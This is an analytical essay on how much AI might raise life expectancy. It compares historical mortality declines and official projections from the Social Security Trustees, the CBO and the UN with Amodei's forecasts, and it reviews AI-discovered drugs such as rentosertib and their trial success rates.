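Most of the early gain in life expectancy came from keeping children alive. About one in eight American babies born in 1900 died within a year, and nearly a quarter of children died before they turned 20. Clean water, waste removal, vaccines, antibiotics and rising living standards went on to prevent most such deaths. Saving a baby adds decades of life, while saving an 80-year-old adds about nine years, so preventing a child's death raises life expectancy far more than preventing a death in old age.

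Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, calculated how much each age group contributed to gains in life expectancy in Switzerland, one of the countries where people live longest. They used cohort life expectancy, so their figures are average gains from one birth year to the next. The figures for people born after 1938 rely partly on forecasts.

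| Ages at which death rates fell | Gain per birth year, born 1900–1938 | Share | Gain per birth year, born 1939–2000 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.24 years | 46% | 0.07 years | 35% |
| 5–20 | 0.06 | 12% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 20–40 | 0.07 | 13% | 0.01 | 5% |
| 40–60 | 0.04 | 8% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Over 60 | 0.11 | 21% | 0.09 | 45% |
| All ages | 0.52 | 100% | 0.20 | 100% |

A rough calculation from American life tables gives a similar split. About half of the 30 years of life expectancy gained since 1900 came from lower death rates before age 20, and only about a sixth from lower death rates after 65. An American who reached 65 in 1900 could expect about 12 more years, compared with nearly 20 today.

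Reducing child mortality can't produce such a gain again. If nobody had died before age 20 in 1900, American life expectancy would have been about 63, or 14 years higher. At 2024 death rates, preventing every death before age 20 would raise life expectancy from 79.0 to 79.7 years. Preventing every death before age 60 would raise it to 83.6.

Further gains in life expectancy have to come mainly from older people, whose death rates have fallen the slowest. This undermines Amodei's argument that another doubling is on trend. If death rates at every age fell by 1% a year, life expectancy would rise by about a tenth of a year each year (0.01 divided by 0.1, the rate at which death rates rise with age). If AI compressed a century of such progress into a decade, life expectancy would rise from 80 to 90 years. In Jones's model, corrected for death rates that rise with age, a gain of that size gives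 a risk cutoff of about 10%.

Doubling life expectancy without slowing aging would require death rates to fall 3,000-fold. That would take 800 years if they fell 1% a year, and about 300 years at the rate they fell for Japanese women between 1970 and 2010. A treatment that slowed aging could work much faster, but it would be unlike the past changes that lowered death rates, so past gains are not evidence that it will arrive.

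### The fastest falls on record

Death rates have sometimes fallen much faster than the long-run average, either in one country or from one disease:

| Death rate or deaths | Period | Fall | Fall per year | Years to halve at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV deaths, United States | 1995–1998 | 69% | 32% | 2 |
| All causes, Japanese women (age-standardised) | 1947–1955 | about 40% | about 6% | 11 |
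| Heart disease, United States (age-standardised) | 1970–2010 | 64% | 2.5% | 27 |

Japan after 1945 is the best precedent for a rapid fall in deaths from all causes. Women's life expectancy rose from 54.0 years in 1947 to 67.8 in 1955, and men's rose almost as much. Deaths from tuberculosis fell from 187 to 52 per 100,000 people, and infant deaths fell from 77 to 40 per 1,000 births.

Japan's death rates could fall so quickly because they started very high and the remedies already existed. The authorities only had to make vaccines, modern sanitation and streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, widely available. A rich country today has no comparable stock of proven, unused remedies. Many poor countries do, so AI that helped them distribute existing medicines might reduce death rates there faster than new drugs could in the United States.

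The fall in AIDS deaths shows how fast a new treatment can reduce deaths. In 1996, doctors began combining several drugs that attack HIV at different points in its life cycle, which made it much harder for the virus to become resistant. About 43,000 Americans died of HIV in 1995, 31,000 in 1996, 16,500 in 1997 and 13,400 in 1998.

This was possible partly because the disease had a single known cause, the drugs worked extremely well, and many patients were already under a doctor's care. American regulators approved one of the new drugs, indinavir, in 42 days, based on blood tests rather than proof of longer survival. Even so, the combination arrived 13 years after scientists identified the virus. Worldwide, AIDS deaths kept rising until about 2004, because most patients lived in countries that couldn't afford the drugs.

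HIV caused just under 2% of American deaths in 1995, so preventing more than two-thirds of them reduced total deaths by only 1.3%. To halve the overall death rate this way, AI would have to produce similar successes against most of the major diseases of old age at about the same time.

Heart disease is a better guide to what medicine can do against a common disease of old age. Its death rate in the United States fell from 493 per 100,000 in 1970 to 179 in 2010. The decline was fastest after 2000, at about 3.6% a year, which is about half the pace needed to halve a death rate in ten years.

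Several changes together caused this decline. People smoked less, and doctors gained drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, bypass surgery, and angioplasty, which opens blocked arteries. Earl Ford and colleagues estimated in 2007 that treatments accounted for about 47% of the fall in deaths from coronary disease between 1980 and 2000, and changes in risk factors such as smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure for about 44%. New drugs alone might therefore have achieved much less.

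Death rates from cardiovascular disease have fallen faster than the overall death rate. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026), death rates from cardiovascular disease, which includes stroke, fell by about 2.1% a year between 1979 and 2024, while the overall death rate fell by 0.82% a year. Cancer death rates fell by 1.1% a year for men and 0.7% for women. Recorded death rates from dementia rose by about 7% a year, partly because doctors now list it more often on death certificates. The decline in cardiovascular death rates has slowed in the last ten years.

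### Has progress slowed down?

Demographers have argued for decades about whether life expectancy will keep rising at its old pace. Oeppen and Vaupel made the best-known case that it will. They found that the highest national life expectancy for women had risen by almost three months a year since 1840, from a little over 45 years in Sweden to almost 85 in Japan. The rise was almost exactly linear. They calculated that the record would reach 100 in about six decades if the trend continued.

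Oeppen and Vaupel also showed how often experts had wrongly announced a limit to life expectancy. In 1928, the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that it could not exceed 64.75 years without some radical innovation. He didn't know that women in New Zealand had already passed that figure in 1921. The limits that Oeppen and Vaupel collected lasted an average of five years after publication before some country exceeded them.

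The linear rise in life expectancy has become harder to sustain, however, because it now depends on reducing death rates among the old. To gain three months of life expectancy a year, death rates must fall by roughly 2.4% a year at every age. Death rates among Japanese women over 65 fell that fast in the second half of the twentieth century. Among Americans over 65, the decline has averaged about a third of that pace since 1900.

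Critics also dispute that life expectancy ever rose in a straight line. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, a reply published by the French demographic institute INED, argues that progress came in phases with different causes. Life expectancy rose more slowly when the main gains came from treating heart disease than it did earlier, when they came from fighting infections. On this view, the next phase could be faster or slower than the last, depending on future medical discoveries.

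The demographer S. Jay Olshansky has argued since 1990 that the large gains in life expectancy are over. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, he recalls that he and his colleagues predicted life expectancy would level off at around 85 years (88 for women and 82 for men). In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (*Nature Aging*, 2024), they checked this prediction against data from 1990 to 2019 for the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very high life expectancy.

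UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*, a summary from Olshansky's university in Chicago, reports that life expectancy in the longest-living populations rose by "only" six and a half years on average after 1990. That is about 2.2 years per decade, close to the 2.4 of Oeppen and Vaupel's line, so this headline result is weaker evidence against Vaupel than it sounds. But the average includes South Korea, which was still catching up and gained far more than most of the others.

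The timing is stronger evidence for a slowdown. Live Science's *Life expectancy is increasing at a slower rate this century* reports that gains slowed most after 2010. If Oeppen and Vaupel's trend had continued, the record life expectancy for women would have been between 90 and 91 years in 2024, but it was 87.1 in Japan and about 88 in Hong Kong. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, Olshansky's team expects only 12.8% of girls born in 2019 to reach 100 even in Hong Kong, and 3.1% in the United States.

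So far, Olshansky's prediction for 2024 looks better than Vaupel's, but his record is mixed. In 1990 he wrote that 50-year-olds should not expect more than 35 further years without a breakthrough against aging, and Japanese women passed that mark in 1996. Other proposed ceilings have risen too. *Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* puts the highest attainable American life expectancy at 90, up from the 85 that the same researchers estimated in 1980.

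Some evidence suggests that human lifespan is not close to a biological limit. If it were, deaths in old age should bunch together just below that limit. *Mortality postponement and compression at older ages in human cohorts* describes earlier research on 20 countries that found no such bunching between 1960 and 2010. Among people who lived past 65, early and late deaths moved to higher ages together.

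Life expectancy in Europe as a whole also rose faster in recent decades. *Analyzing Longevity Trends* (Lee, Tsui and Yon, 2024) found an average gain of 5.08 years across 50 countries between 1999 and 2019, compared with 3.50 years between 1980 and 2000. Many of these countries were recovering from the surge in deaths that followed the collapse of the Soviet Union, so the faster average gain is weak evidence about the countries with the highest life expectancy.

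Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and thinks treatments to slow aging could break through it. He and Vaupel therefore disagreed mainly about what ordinary medical progress would achieve.

Andrade and colleagues' cohort figures are less noisy than yearly ones. Across 23 rich countries, the highest cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year for women born between 1900 and 1938. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. All six forecasting methods they used predict a slower rise for women born between 1939 and 2000, of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none predicts an average lifespan of 100 for any of these birth years.

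Forecasters have been too pessimistic before, so Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could already observe. One widely used method, Lee–Carter, underestimated those lifespans by an average of 2.4 years. An error of that size would explain 79% of the gap between its forecast for the next 20 birth years and the old trend. The most accurate method was off by 0.4 years, which would explain 13% of its gap.

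More than half of the Swiss slowdown comes from death rates before age five, which are already known for everyone in the study, so faster progress against the diseases of old age can't change that part. Andrade and colleagues also recalculated the gains with future death rates falling twice as fast as they forecast, which is a useful test for a moderate speed-up from AI. In Switzerland, the gain in average lifespan would rise from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 of the early twentieth century. This would add about seven years to the average life of someone born in 2000.

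## Official projections that leave AI out

The trustees of Social Security, America's public pension system, expect the national death rate to fall by about 0.73% a year until 2100. At that pace it would halve by about 2120. In the fastest of their three scenarios it would halve by the mid-2070s, nearly 40 years after Amodei expects cancer and heart disease to be gone.

The Trustees don't mention AI in their mortality assumptions, which describe how long people would live if medicine kept improving roughly as it has before. Any estimate of AI's benefit has to start from a baseline like this.

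### American projections to 2056

In *The Demographic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the federal budget, compares its life expectancy forecast with two others. The table updates the Trustees' figures with those from *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026).

| Forecaster and edition | Life expectancy in 2026 | Life expectancy in 2056 |
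|---|---|---|
| Social Security Trustees, 2026 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | 79.0 | 82.3 |
| Census Bureau, 2023 | 80.2 | 83.8 |

The Congressional Budget Office projects death rates by extending past trends separately for each five-year age group. Until 2028, it assumes that death rates change at roughly the pace of 2010 to 2019, when they improved slowly overall and rose among some younger adults. After 2028, it uses the average pace of 1950 to 2019. It names advances in medical technology as one reason the long-term figures are uncertain, but doesn't estimate their effect.

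Small changes in the data can move these projections noticeably. The Trustees' 2025 report projected that life expectancy would reach 82.1 years in 2056, and the 2026 report lowered that by about five months, mainly because the actuaries changed which past years they use to measure the trend.

All the figures above are period life expectancies. Bye and colleagues also give a cohort life expectancy of 84.3 years for babies born in 2026. This is 5.4 years more than the period figure because the Trustees expect death rates to keep falling throughout those babies' lives.

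A risk cutoff for a newborn should therefore use 84.3 years as the life expectancy without AI. If AI halved death rates within a few years and medicine then stopped improving, life expectancy would rise to about 87. The simple cutoff would be 9% measured against today's 78.9 years but 3% measured against 84.3, because ordinary progress would have delivered most of the gain anyway. If ordinary progress continued on top of the halving, the cutoff would go back up to about 9%. The choice of baseline matters much less for older people. A 65-year-old in 2026 has 19.7 years left on the period measure and 20.5 on the cohort measure.

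### How the Trustees project death rates

The Trustees divide deaths into six causes and the population into five age groups, and assume a rate of decline for each combination. They start from recent trends, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 to 2023, and move gradually to long-run rates that apply from 2050. The long-run rates are a matter of judgement, informed by past declines and by advice from medical researchers. The Social Security Administration lists these for men aged 65 to 84:

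| Cause of death | Annual fall, 1979–2024 | Annual fall, 2014–2024 | Assumed annual fall after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 2.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| Cancer | 1.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Respiratory disease | 0.7% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Violence and accidents | 0.0% | −2.1% | 0.5% |
| Dementia | −6.0% | −0.6% | 0.1% |
| All other causes | −0.4% | −1.2% | 0.3% |
| Total | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

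Under this method, the projected decline in mortality slows over time. Deaths from cardiovascular disease fall fastest, so they become a smaller share of the total, and the causes that barely improve come to dominate. Among people aged 65 to 84, the overall decline slows from 0.82% a year before 2050 to 0.70% afterwards, even though the Trustees don't expect medicine to get worse at treating any particular disease.

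The projections differ most from Amodei's predictions on dementia. With a decline of 0.1% a year, death rates from dementia would fall by 7% in 75 years, while Amodei expects Alzheimer's, its most common cause, to be gone in less than ten years. The government researchers the actuaries consulted were pessimistic about major breakthroughs against dementia "in the near future, and even beyond".

The Trustees cut the long-run rates of decline to a third in their slow scenario and double them in their fast one, which they call "high-cost" because people who live longer collect more pension. The overall death rate falls by 0.25% a year in the slow scenario and 1.28% in the fast one. By 2100 it is 17% lower than in 2025 in the slow scenario, 42% lower in the main one and 62% lower in the fast one. Life expectancy in 2100 is 85.3 years in the main scenario, which suggests about 81 in the slow scenario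 and 90 in the fast one.

If AI's only effect were to move the United States from the main scenario to the fast one, a baby born in 2026 would live about four years longer on average. The simple risk cutoff for that baby would be about 5%.

The Trustees see good reason to expect further breakthroughs in medical technology, but they expect antibiotics, clean water, wider access to doctors and rising living standards to contribute much less than they did in the past. Health spending grew from 5% of American GDP in 1960 to 18% in 2024, and they don't think it can keep growing at that pace. They add that nobody has verifiably lived beyond 122, and that raising this maximum would require a fundamental change in the aging process. They think such a change may be possible, but see no clear evidence that it will happen within the 75 years they project.

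They would need a strong reason to assume otherwise, since the projections determine how much money the pension system appears to need. But the judgement is about what the evidence supports today, and the document doesn't examine how AI could affect the pace of aging research.

### Projections for the world

As of September 2026, the UN's current edition is *World Population Prospects 2024*. Life expectancy has returned to its level before Covid in nearly all countries, according to Population Education's (2025) summary of the report. The UN's figure for global life expectancy in 2026 is 73.8 years, according to INED, and its main projection for 2054 is 77.4, a gain of about seven weeks a year.

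The UN projects life expectancy first and then derives the death rates at each age, the reverse of the American agencies' order. For each country, its statisticians fit a curve relating past gains in life expectancy to the level the country had already reached. Gains tend to be small where life expectancy is very low, largest in the middle of the range, where vaccines and clean water save many children, and smaller again where most deaths occur in old age. The curve for a country with little data relies more on data from other countries.

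The model then simulates many possible futures for each country, with random variation around the curve, and the UN publishes the median. The UN also publishes ranges that should contain the true figure with a stated probability, and a scenario in which death rates stop changing, but no high and low mortality variants like the Trustees' scenarios. The ranges reflect how irregular progress has been since 1950, so they cannot account for a treatment unlike anything in that record.

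The Global Burden of Disease project, based at the University of Washington, forecast in *The Lancet* in 2024 that world life expectancy would rise from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.1 in 2050, a slightly faster rise than the UN projects. Its forecast for the United States in 2050 is 80.4 years, lower than the Trustees' 81.2. Its researchers forecast deaths from each cause using trends in income, education and risks such as smoking and obesity. Their more optimistic scenarios estimate the effect of removing known risks, for example by cleaning up the air or vaccinating more children, but none estimates the effect of new medicines.

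These forecasts are similar partly because they are based on the same history. Their agreement is good evidence about what will happen if current trends continue, but it adds little evidence about whether they will.

### Experts who wanted faster or slower declines

Panels of outside experts regularly review the Trustees' assumptions, and every one since 1999 has recommended a faster fall in mortality. For people aged 65 and over, the six panels' recommendations ranged from 0.86% to 1.26% a year, while the Trustees' own assumption stayed between 0.50% and 0.71%. Most of these recommendations concern future years. So far the panels' recommendations look closer, because death rates in this age group have fallen by about 1.1% a year since 1999, but nearly all the rapid decline came before 2010.

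Doctors and medical researchers have sometimes been more pessimistic than the Trustees. In a 2016 study at Johns Hopkins University, a group of them expected death rates from cardiovascular disease among people aged 85 and over to fall by 0.5% to 0.6% a year until 2040. The Trustees assume 1.5% in the long run.

In the latest criticism, *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, the economist Alicia Munnell (2026) praises the Trustees for finally accepting that birth rates won't recover, but calls their new assumptions on mortality and productivity "unpersuasive". She thinks these assumptions make the damage to the system's finances look smaller than it is. Higher death rates save a pension system money, and the Trustees' changes to their mortality data slightly improved the system's projected balance.

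These disagreements are over a few tenths of a percentage point in the annual rate of mortality decline. The two most recent panels wanted an overall decline of 1% a year, which would raise the Trustees' projected life expectancy for 2100 by only about two years.

*Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), a paper by the UK Government Actuary's Department, lists AI-enabled diagnostics among the innovations that could change future life expectancy, alongside obesity drugs, Alzheimer's treatments and precision medicine for cancer, but it doesn't quantify the effect of any of them. The official British projections assume that death rates will eventually fall by 1.1% a year, with variants of 0.5% and 1.5%. Forecasters recently lowered the main figure from 1.2% because mortality improvements had slowed and their future was very uncertain.

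The department admits that past projections did badly. From the 1980s to the 2000s, British forecasters repeatedly underestimated how fast death rates would fall, particularly for men, because they missed the rapid progress against heart disease. After 2011 that progress stalled, and their forecasts became too optimistic. Both errors came from expecting recent trends to continue. The department warns that the range of possible life expectancies is probably much wider than its variant projections cover.

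### The optimists' forecasts in the same units

Amodei's forecasts are about cures and lifespans. Converting them into annual declines in death rates, the measure actuaries use, shows how far they are from the official range. The figures below are for the United States and, apart from the Trustees' scenarios, use 2026 as the starting year.

| Projection or forecast | Annual fall in death rates | Life expectancy reached |
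|---|---|---|
| Trustees, slow scenario | 0.25% | about 81 in 2100 |
| Trustees, main scenario | 0.73% | 85 in 2100 |
| Trustees, fast scenario | 1.28% | about 90 in 2100 |
| Death rates halved by 2050 | 2.8% | about 87 in 2050 |
| Cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's gone by 2036 | 6% | about 86 in 2036 |
| Death rates halved by 2036 | 6.7% | about 87 in 2036 |
| Lifespan doubled to 150 by 2036 | about 50% | 150 in 2036 |

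Halving death rates by 2050 would require them to fall more than twice as fast as in the Trustees' fast scenario. They would also have to fall faster than they did in 1936 to 1954 and 1968 to 1982, the long periods of fastest decline in American history, when they fell by about 2% a year. Halving them by 2036 would require more than three times that pace, and would give Americans a longer life expectancy that year than the Trustees' main scenario projects for 2100.

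The last row assumes that death rates fall by the same percentage at every age, in which case they would have to halve every year for ten years. A treatment that slowed aging could reach the same result with a very different pattern of declines. The 2036 date also assumes that powerful AI arrives soon.

Amodei is forecasting a break with past trends, so the large gap between his forecast and the official projections doesn't show that he is wrong. A projection made in 1935 from earlier death rates would have missed the effect of antibiotics, and the official methods would miss a comparable discovery today. If AI does produce one, the evidence will appear in laboratories and clinical trials years before it appears in national death rates.

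### Longevity escape velocity

Some futurists expect medicine to reach **longevity escape velocity**, the point when each year of research adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea in the early 2000s. People would still age, but new treatments would arrive fast enough to keep their risk of death from rising.

In the table's units, this is a fall in death rates of almost 10% a year. A person's risk of dying rises by about 10% with each birthday, so if medicine cut death rates at every age by the same proportion each year, that person's risk would stay constant as they aged. The Social Security Administration reports a 1% annual decline in death rates since 1900, and a tenfold speed-up would be just enough to keep the risk from rising.

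Escape velocity would extend the lives of the young far more than those of the old. In the earlier example population, a 40-year-old has a 0.10% chance of dying within the year. If that chance never rose, the 40-year-old could expect to live almost another 1,000 years. An 80-year-old whose chance stayed at 5.6% a year could expect about 18 more years, compared with 8.6 without the improvement.

Death rates would also have to keep falling at this pace indefinitely. If they did so for ten years and then stopped, everyone would have the death rates that people ten years younger have today, and life expectancy would be about 90.

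The best-known forecast of longevity escape velocity comes from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who told the *Guardian* in 2024 that he expected it in the early 2030s. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that life expectancy would be over 100 by 2019. In the United States it was 78.7 that year, only about two years higher than when he made the prediction. Confident forecasts that life expectancy would soon reach a ceiling have also failed.

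In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet Olshansky that somebody already alive would reach 150 with a sound mind by 2150. Each put $150 into an investment fund, and they doubled their stakes in 2016. They hope the fund will be worth hundreds of millions of dollars by 2150, when it goes to the winner's heirs.

Austad almost certainly needs a breakthrough against aging to win his bet. If people over 110 kept dying at a rate of 50% a year, a 110-year-old would have about a one in a trillion chance of reaching 150. But Austad needs only one survivor among the roughly six billion people alive in 2000, so he could win even if the average lifespan never came close to Amodei's 150.

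## Rentosertib and the record of AI-discovered drugs

As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). One of the closest to approval is rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Even if rentosertib prevented every death from IPF, annual American deaths would fall by less than 1%.

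An **AI-discovered drug** is one whose target or molecule researchers found or designed mainly with AI, though studies define the term differently. The target is what the drug acts on in the body, usually a protein. Researchers test a promising molecule on people in three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, phase 2 tests whether the drug helps patients, and phase 3 checks that benefit in a larger trial.

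### How AI chose the target and designed the molecule

Doctors already have three approved drugs for IPF, but these only slow the scarring. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI to look for a new target and then design a drug for it.

The company's target-finding software combined molecular measurements of lung tissue from IPF patients, maps of how proteins interact, and text from scientific papers, clinical trials and grant applications. Several algorithms ranked genes by how promising they looked. The researchers narrowed the search to kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, and filtered for new targets that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK ranked first among those that remained.

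Biologists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, and chemists had made molecules that block it. But nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF, so AI's contribution was to connect this knowledge to the disease.

A second program then generated molecules to fit the pocket where TNIK binds ATP, the cell's fuel. The researchers set it to favour molecules that also reached into a cavity behind the pocket. This cavity varies more between kinases, so a drug that fills it is less likely to block the wrong one. Chemists made and tested the best designs. The early ones blocked TNIK strongly but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Rentosertib was the result of fixing these problems.

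Choosing rentosertib's target and designing the molecule took about 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says early drug discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, while it averages 12 to 18 months and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

Later steps have been much less unusual. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, told reporters that after the discovery stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's timeline, which the table combines with the dates of the earlier steps:

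| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies TNIK | End of 2019 |
| Researchers settle on the molecule | About 18 months later |
| First results from phase 2a | 2024 |
| First patient in phase 3 | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins phase 3 | November 2028 |
| First results from phase 3 | December 2029 |
| Possible approval | September 2030 |

If everything goes to plan, rentosertib will have taken nearly 11 years to develop. At the usual pace, discovery would have taken one to two and a half years longer, so AI shortened the total by roughly 10% to 20%. Even if AI had done the first 18 months of work instantly, more than nine years would have remained. Amodei's tenfold speed-up therefore depends on shortening the trials or running many more of them at once.

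### The phase 2a trial

After a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy volunteers, Insilico tested rentosertib on 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis at 22 sites in China and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. The trial lasted 12 weeks, and patients kept taking their usual medicines.

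The trial was mainly a test of safety. About as many patients had side effects on the placebo as on the drug. Rare problems included liver damage, diarrhoea and low potassium, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo, a difference of about 119 mL.

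With about 18 patients in each group, chance could account for much of that. The published confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for the placebo group. Combining them suggests a true benefit of between nothing and about 240 mL. Insilico said, according to the trade publication GEN, that lung capacity improved at every dose, with the best result at 60 mg once a day. But patients who took the same daily total as two 30 mg doses did less well. One large dose may work better than two small ones, or the 60 mg group may have done better by chance.

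Twelve weeks is also a short time for a disease that progresses over years. *Pamufetinib (TAS-115) for chronic fibrosing interstitial lung diseases with a progressive phenotype* reports a trial of a different drug in patients with IPF and similar diseases. Patients on the higher dose did not lose lung capacity until week 10, but by week 26 they were losing it faster than the control group, at an estimated 158 mL against 64 mL. A 12-week trial could have made that drug look effective.

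If rentosertib's benefit lasted, it would be about as large as that of inhaled treprostinil, an older drug found without AI. *Efficacy and Safety of Inhaled Treprostinil in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* combines two year-long trials and puts treprostinil's benefit at 111 mL, with a margin of error (78 to 145 mL) much narrower than rentosertib's.

A second phase 2a trial of rentosertib, in the United States, has gone slowly. It began in February 2024 with a target of 60 patients. In June 2026, four months after its planned end, it was still recruiting toward a reduced target of 40, according to PlainTrial, a website that copies the official trial registry. The best evidence for the drug therefore comes from a single small trial in one country.

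### The phase 3 trial

Insilico Medicine announced on September 9, 2026, that it had dosed the first patient in a phase 3 trial of rentosertib. The company plans to enrol 320 patients over 40 at about 50 sites and compare the drug with a placebo for 52 weeks. Carol Satler, who leads the programme, says the trial aims to find out whether the improvement in lung function becomes a meaningful benefit for patients.

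The trial is big enough to confirm a gain of 119 mL, but probably too small to show whether patients live longer. Lung capacity is a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement researchers use in place of survival because it changes sooner and in more patients. The main trial of nerandomilast, the newest approved IPF drug, enrolled more than 1,100 people. Patients on the higher dose had a 34% lower risk of death than those on the placebo, but the margin of error ranged from a 59% reduction to an 8% increase. Insilico's trial has less than a third as many patients, so the drug's effect on survival would have to be very large for the trial to detect it.

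### Success rates in phases 1 and 2

Jayatunga and colleagues published the best-known count of AI-discovered drugs in a 2024 Boston Consulting Group (BCG) analysis. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 biotech companies built around AI and found 75 drugs that had entered human trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* explains that they used a broad definition, which included vaccines, old drugs for which AI had found a new use, and ordinary drugs aimed at targets AI had found.

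| | Drugs with results | Successes | Success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 24 | 21 | 87.5% | 68–97% |
| Phase 2 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12–74% |

The margins of error are calculated from the counts. For drugs in general, about half succeed in phase 1 and about 40% in phase 2, according to the online magazine ProMarket. AI-discovered drugs' advantage in phase 1 is too large to be luck alone. In phase 2, ten results are too few to tell whether they do much better than other drugs, much worse, or the same.

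At the rates in the table, 87 or 88 of every 100 AI-discovered drugs that enter trials would pass phase 1, and 35 would pass phase 2. Of 100 ordinary drugs, about 50 pass phase 1 and 20 pass phase 2, so 75% more AI-discovered drugs would pass both phases. BCG regards the net effect as modest, according to ProMarket, but this increase is larger than that description suggests.

AI may not be the only reason for these results. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and on types of molecule that seldom cause safety problems. Such drugs would do well in phase 1 whether or not AI designed them. A fair test would compare AI-discovered drugs with conventional drugs for the same targets.

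More recent data are still inconclusive. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes an analysis, presented at a cancer conference that year, that counted 117 drugs developed with AI at 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1, but only eight had completed phase 2. This count and the earlier one use different definitions, so comparing them can't show a trend, but in both, very few drugs had completed phase 2.

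### The most advanced drugs and the failures

Drugs have reached the late stages of testing with very different amounts of help from AI:

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, Takeda | Psoriasis | Helped design a molecule for a known target | Awaiting approval |
| GB-0895, Generate Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | In phase 3 |
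| Rentosertib, Insilico | IPF | Chose the target and designed the molecule | In phase 3 |
| REC-994, Recursion | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Matched an existing compound to the disease | Dropped after showing little benefit |
| A2A blocker, Exscientia | Cancer | Helped design the molecule | Stopped after a competitor's poor results |
| BEN-2293, BenevolentAI | Eczema | Helped choose the target | Failed in phase 2 |
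| DSP-1181, Exscientia and Sumitomo | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Helped design the molecule | Dropped after phase 1 |

Zasocitinib could be the first AI-discovered drug to win approval, if it counts as one. American regulators should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The drug's designers relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, and used machine learning to search more molecules than they could simulate. People disagree about whether to call this AI or computational chemistry. IntuitionLabs describes rentosertib as the AI drug furthest along in development, which implies that zasocitinib doesn't qualify.

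Insilico calls its rentosertib trial the first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. But Generate began phase 3 trials of GB-0895 in December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Insilico has a better case for the narrower claim that rentosertib is the first drug to reach phase 3 with both a target and a molecule from AI.

The failures had different causes. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that REC-994 had limited effect in patients, and that BenevolentAI cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug didn't work. DSP-1181 seemed safe in phase 1, and *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies often drop such drugs for commercial as well as scientific reasons.

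On the broadest definition, an AI-discovered treatment has already been approved and saved lives. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might help against Covid and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis pill. In the large British trial RECOVERY, 12% of hospital patients who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who received usual care alone. American regulators approved it for Covid in May 2022, little more than two years after the suggestion. Approval could come this quickly because doctors already knew the drug was reasonably safe, companies already made it, and hospitals had many Covid patients who could join trials.

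### Why better molecules may not be enough

A molecule can block its target perfectly and still do nothing for the patient if the target doesn't drive the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* uses this to explain the success rates. Phase 1 mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and whether the body absorbs it and keeps it long enough. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI-discovered drugs have no visible advantage there. Ren and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in phase 2, years later.

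Suppose a company has ten possible targets and four of them are right. With AI, it might design all ten drugs in one year instead of three and reach phase 2 two years sooner, but six of the drugs would still fail. Faster design lets the company try more targets for the same money, though the success rate rises only if AI also helps pick the targets.

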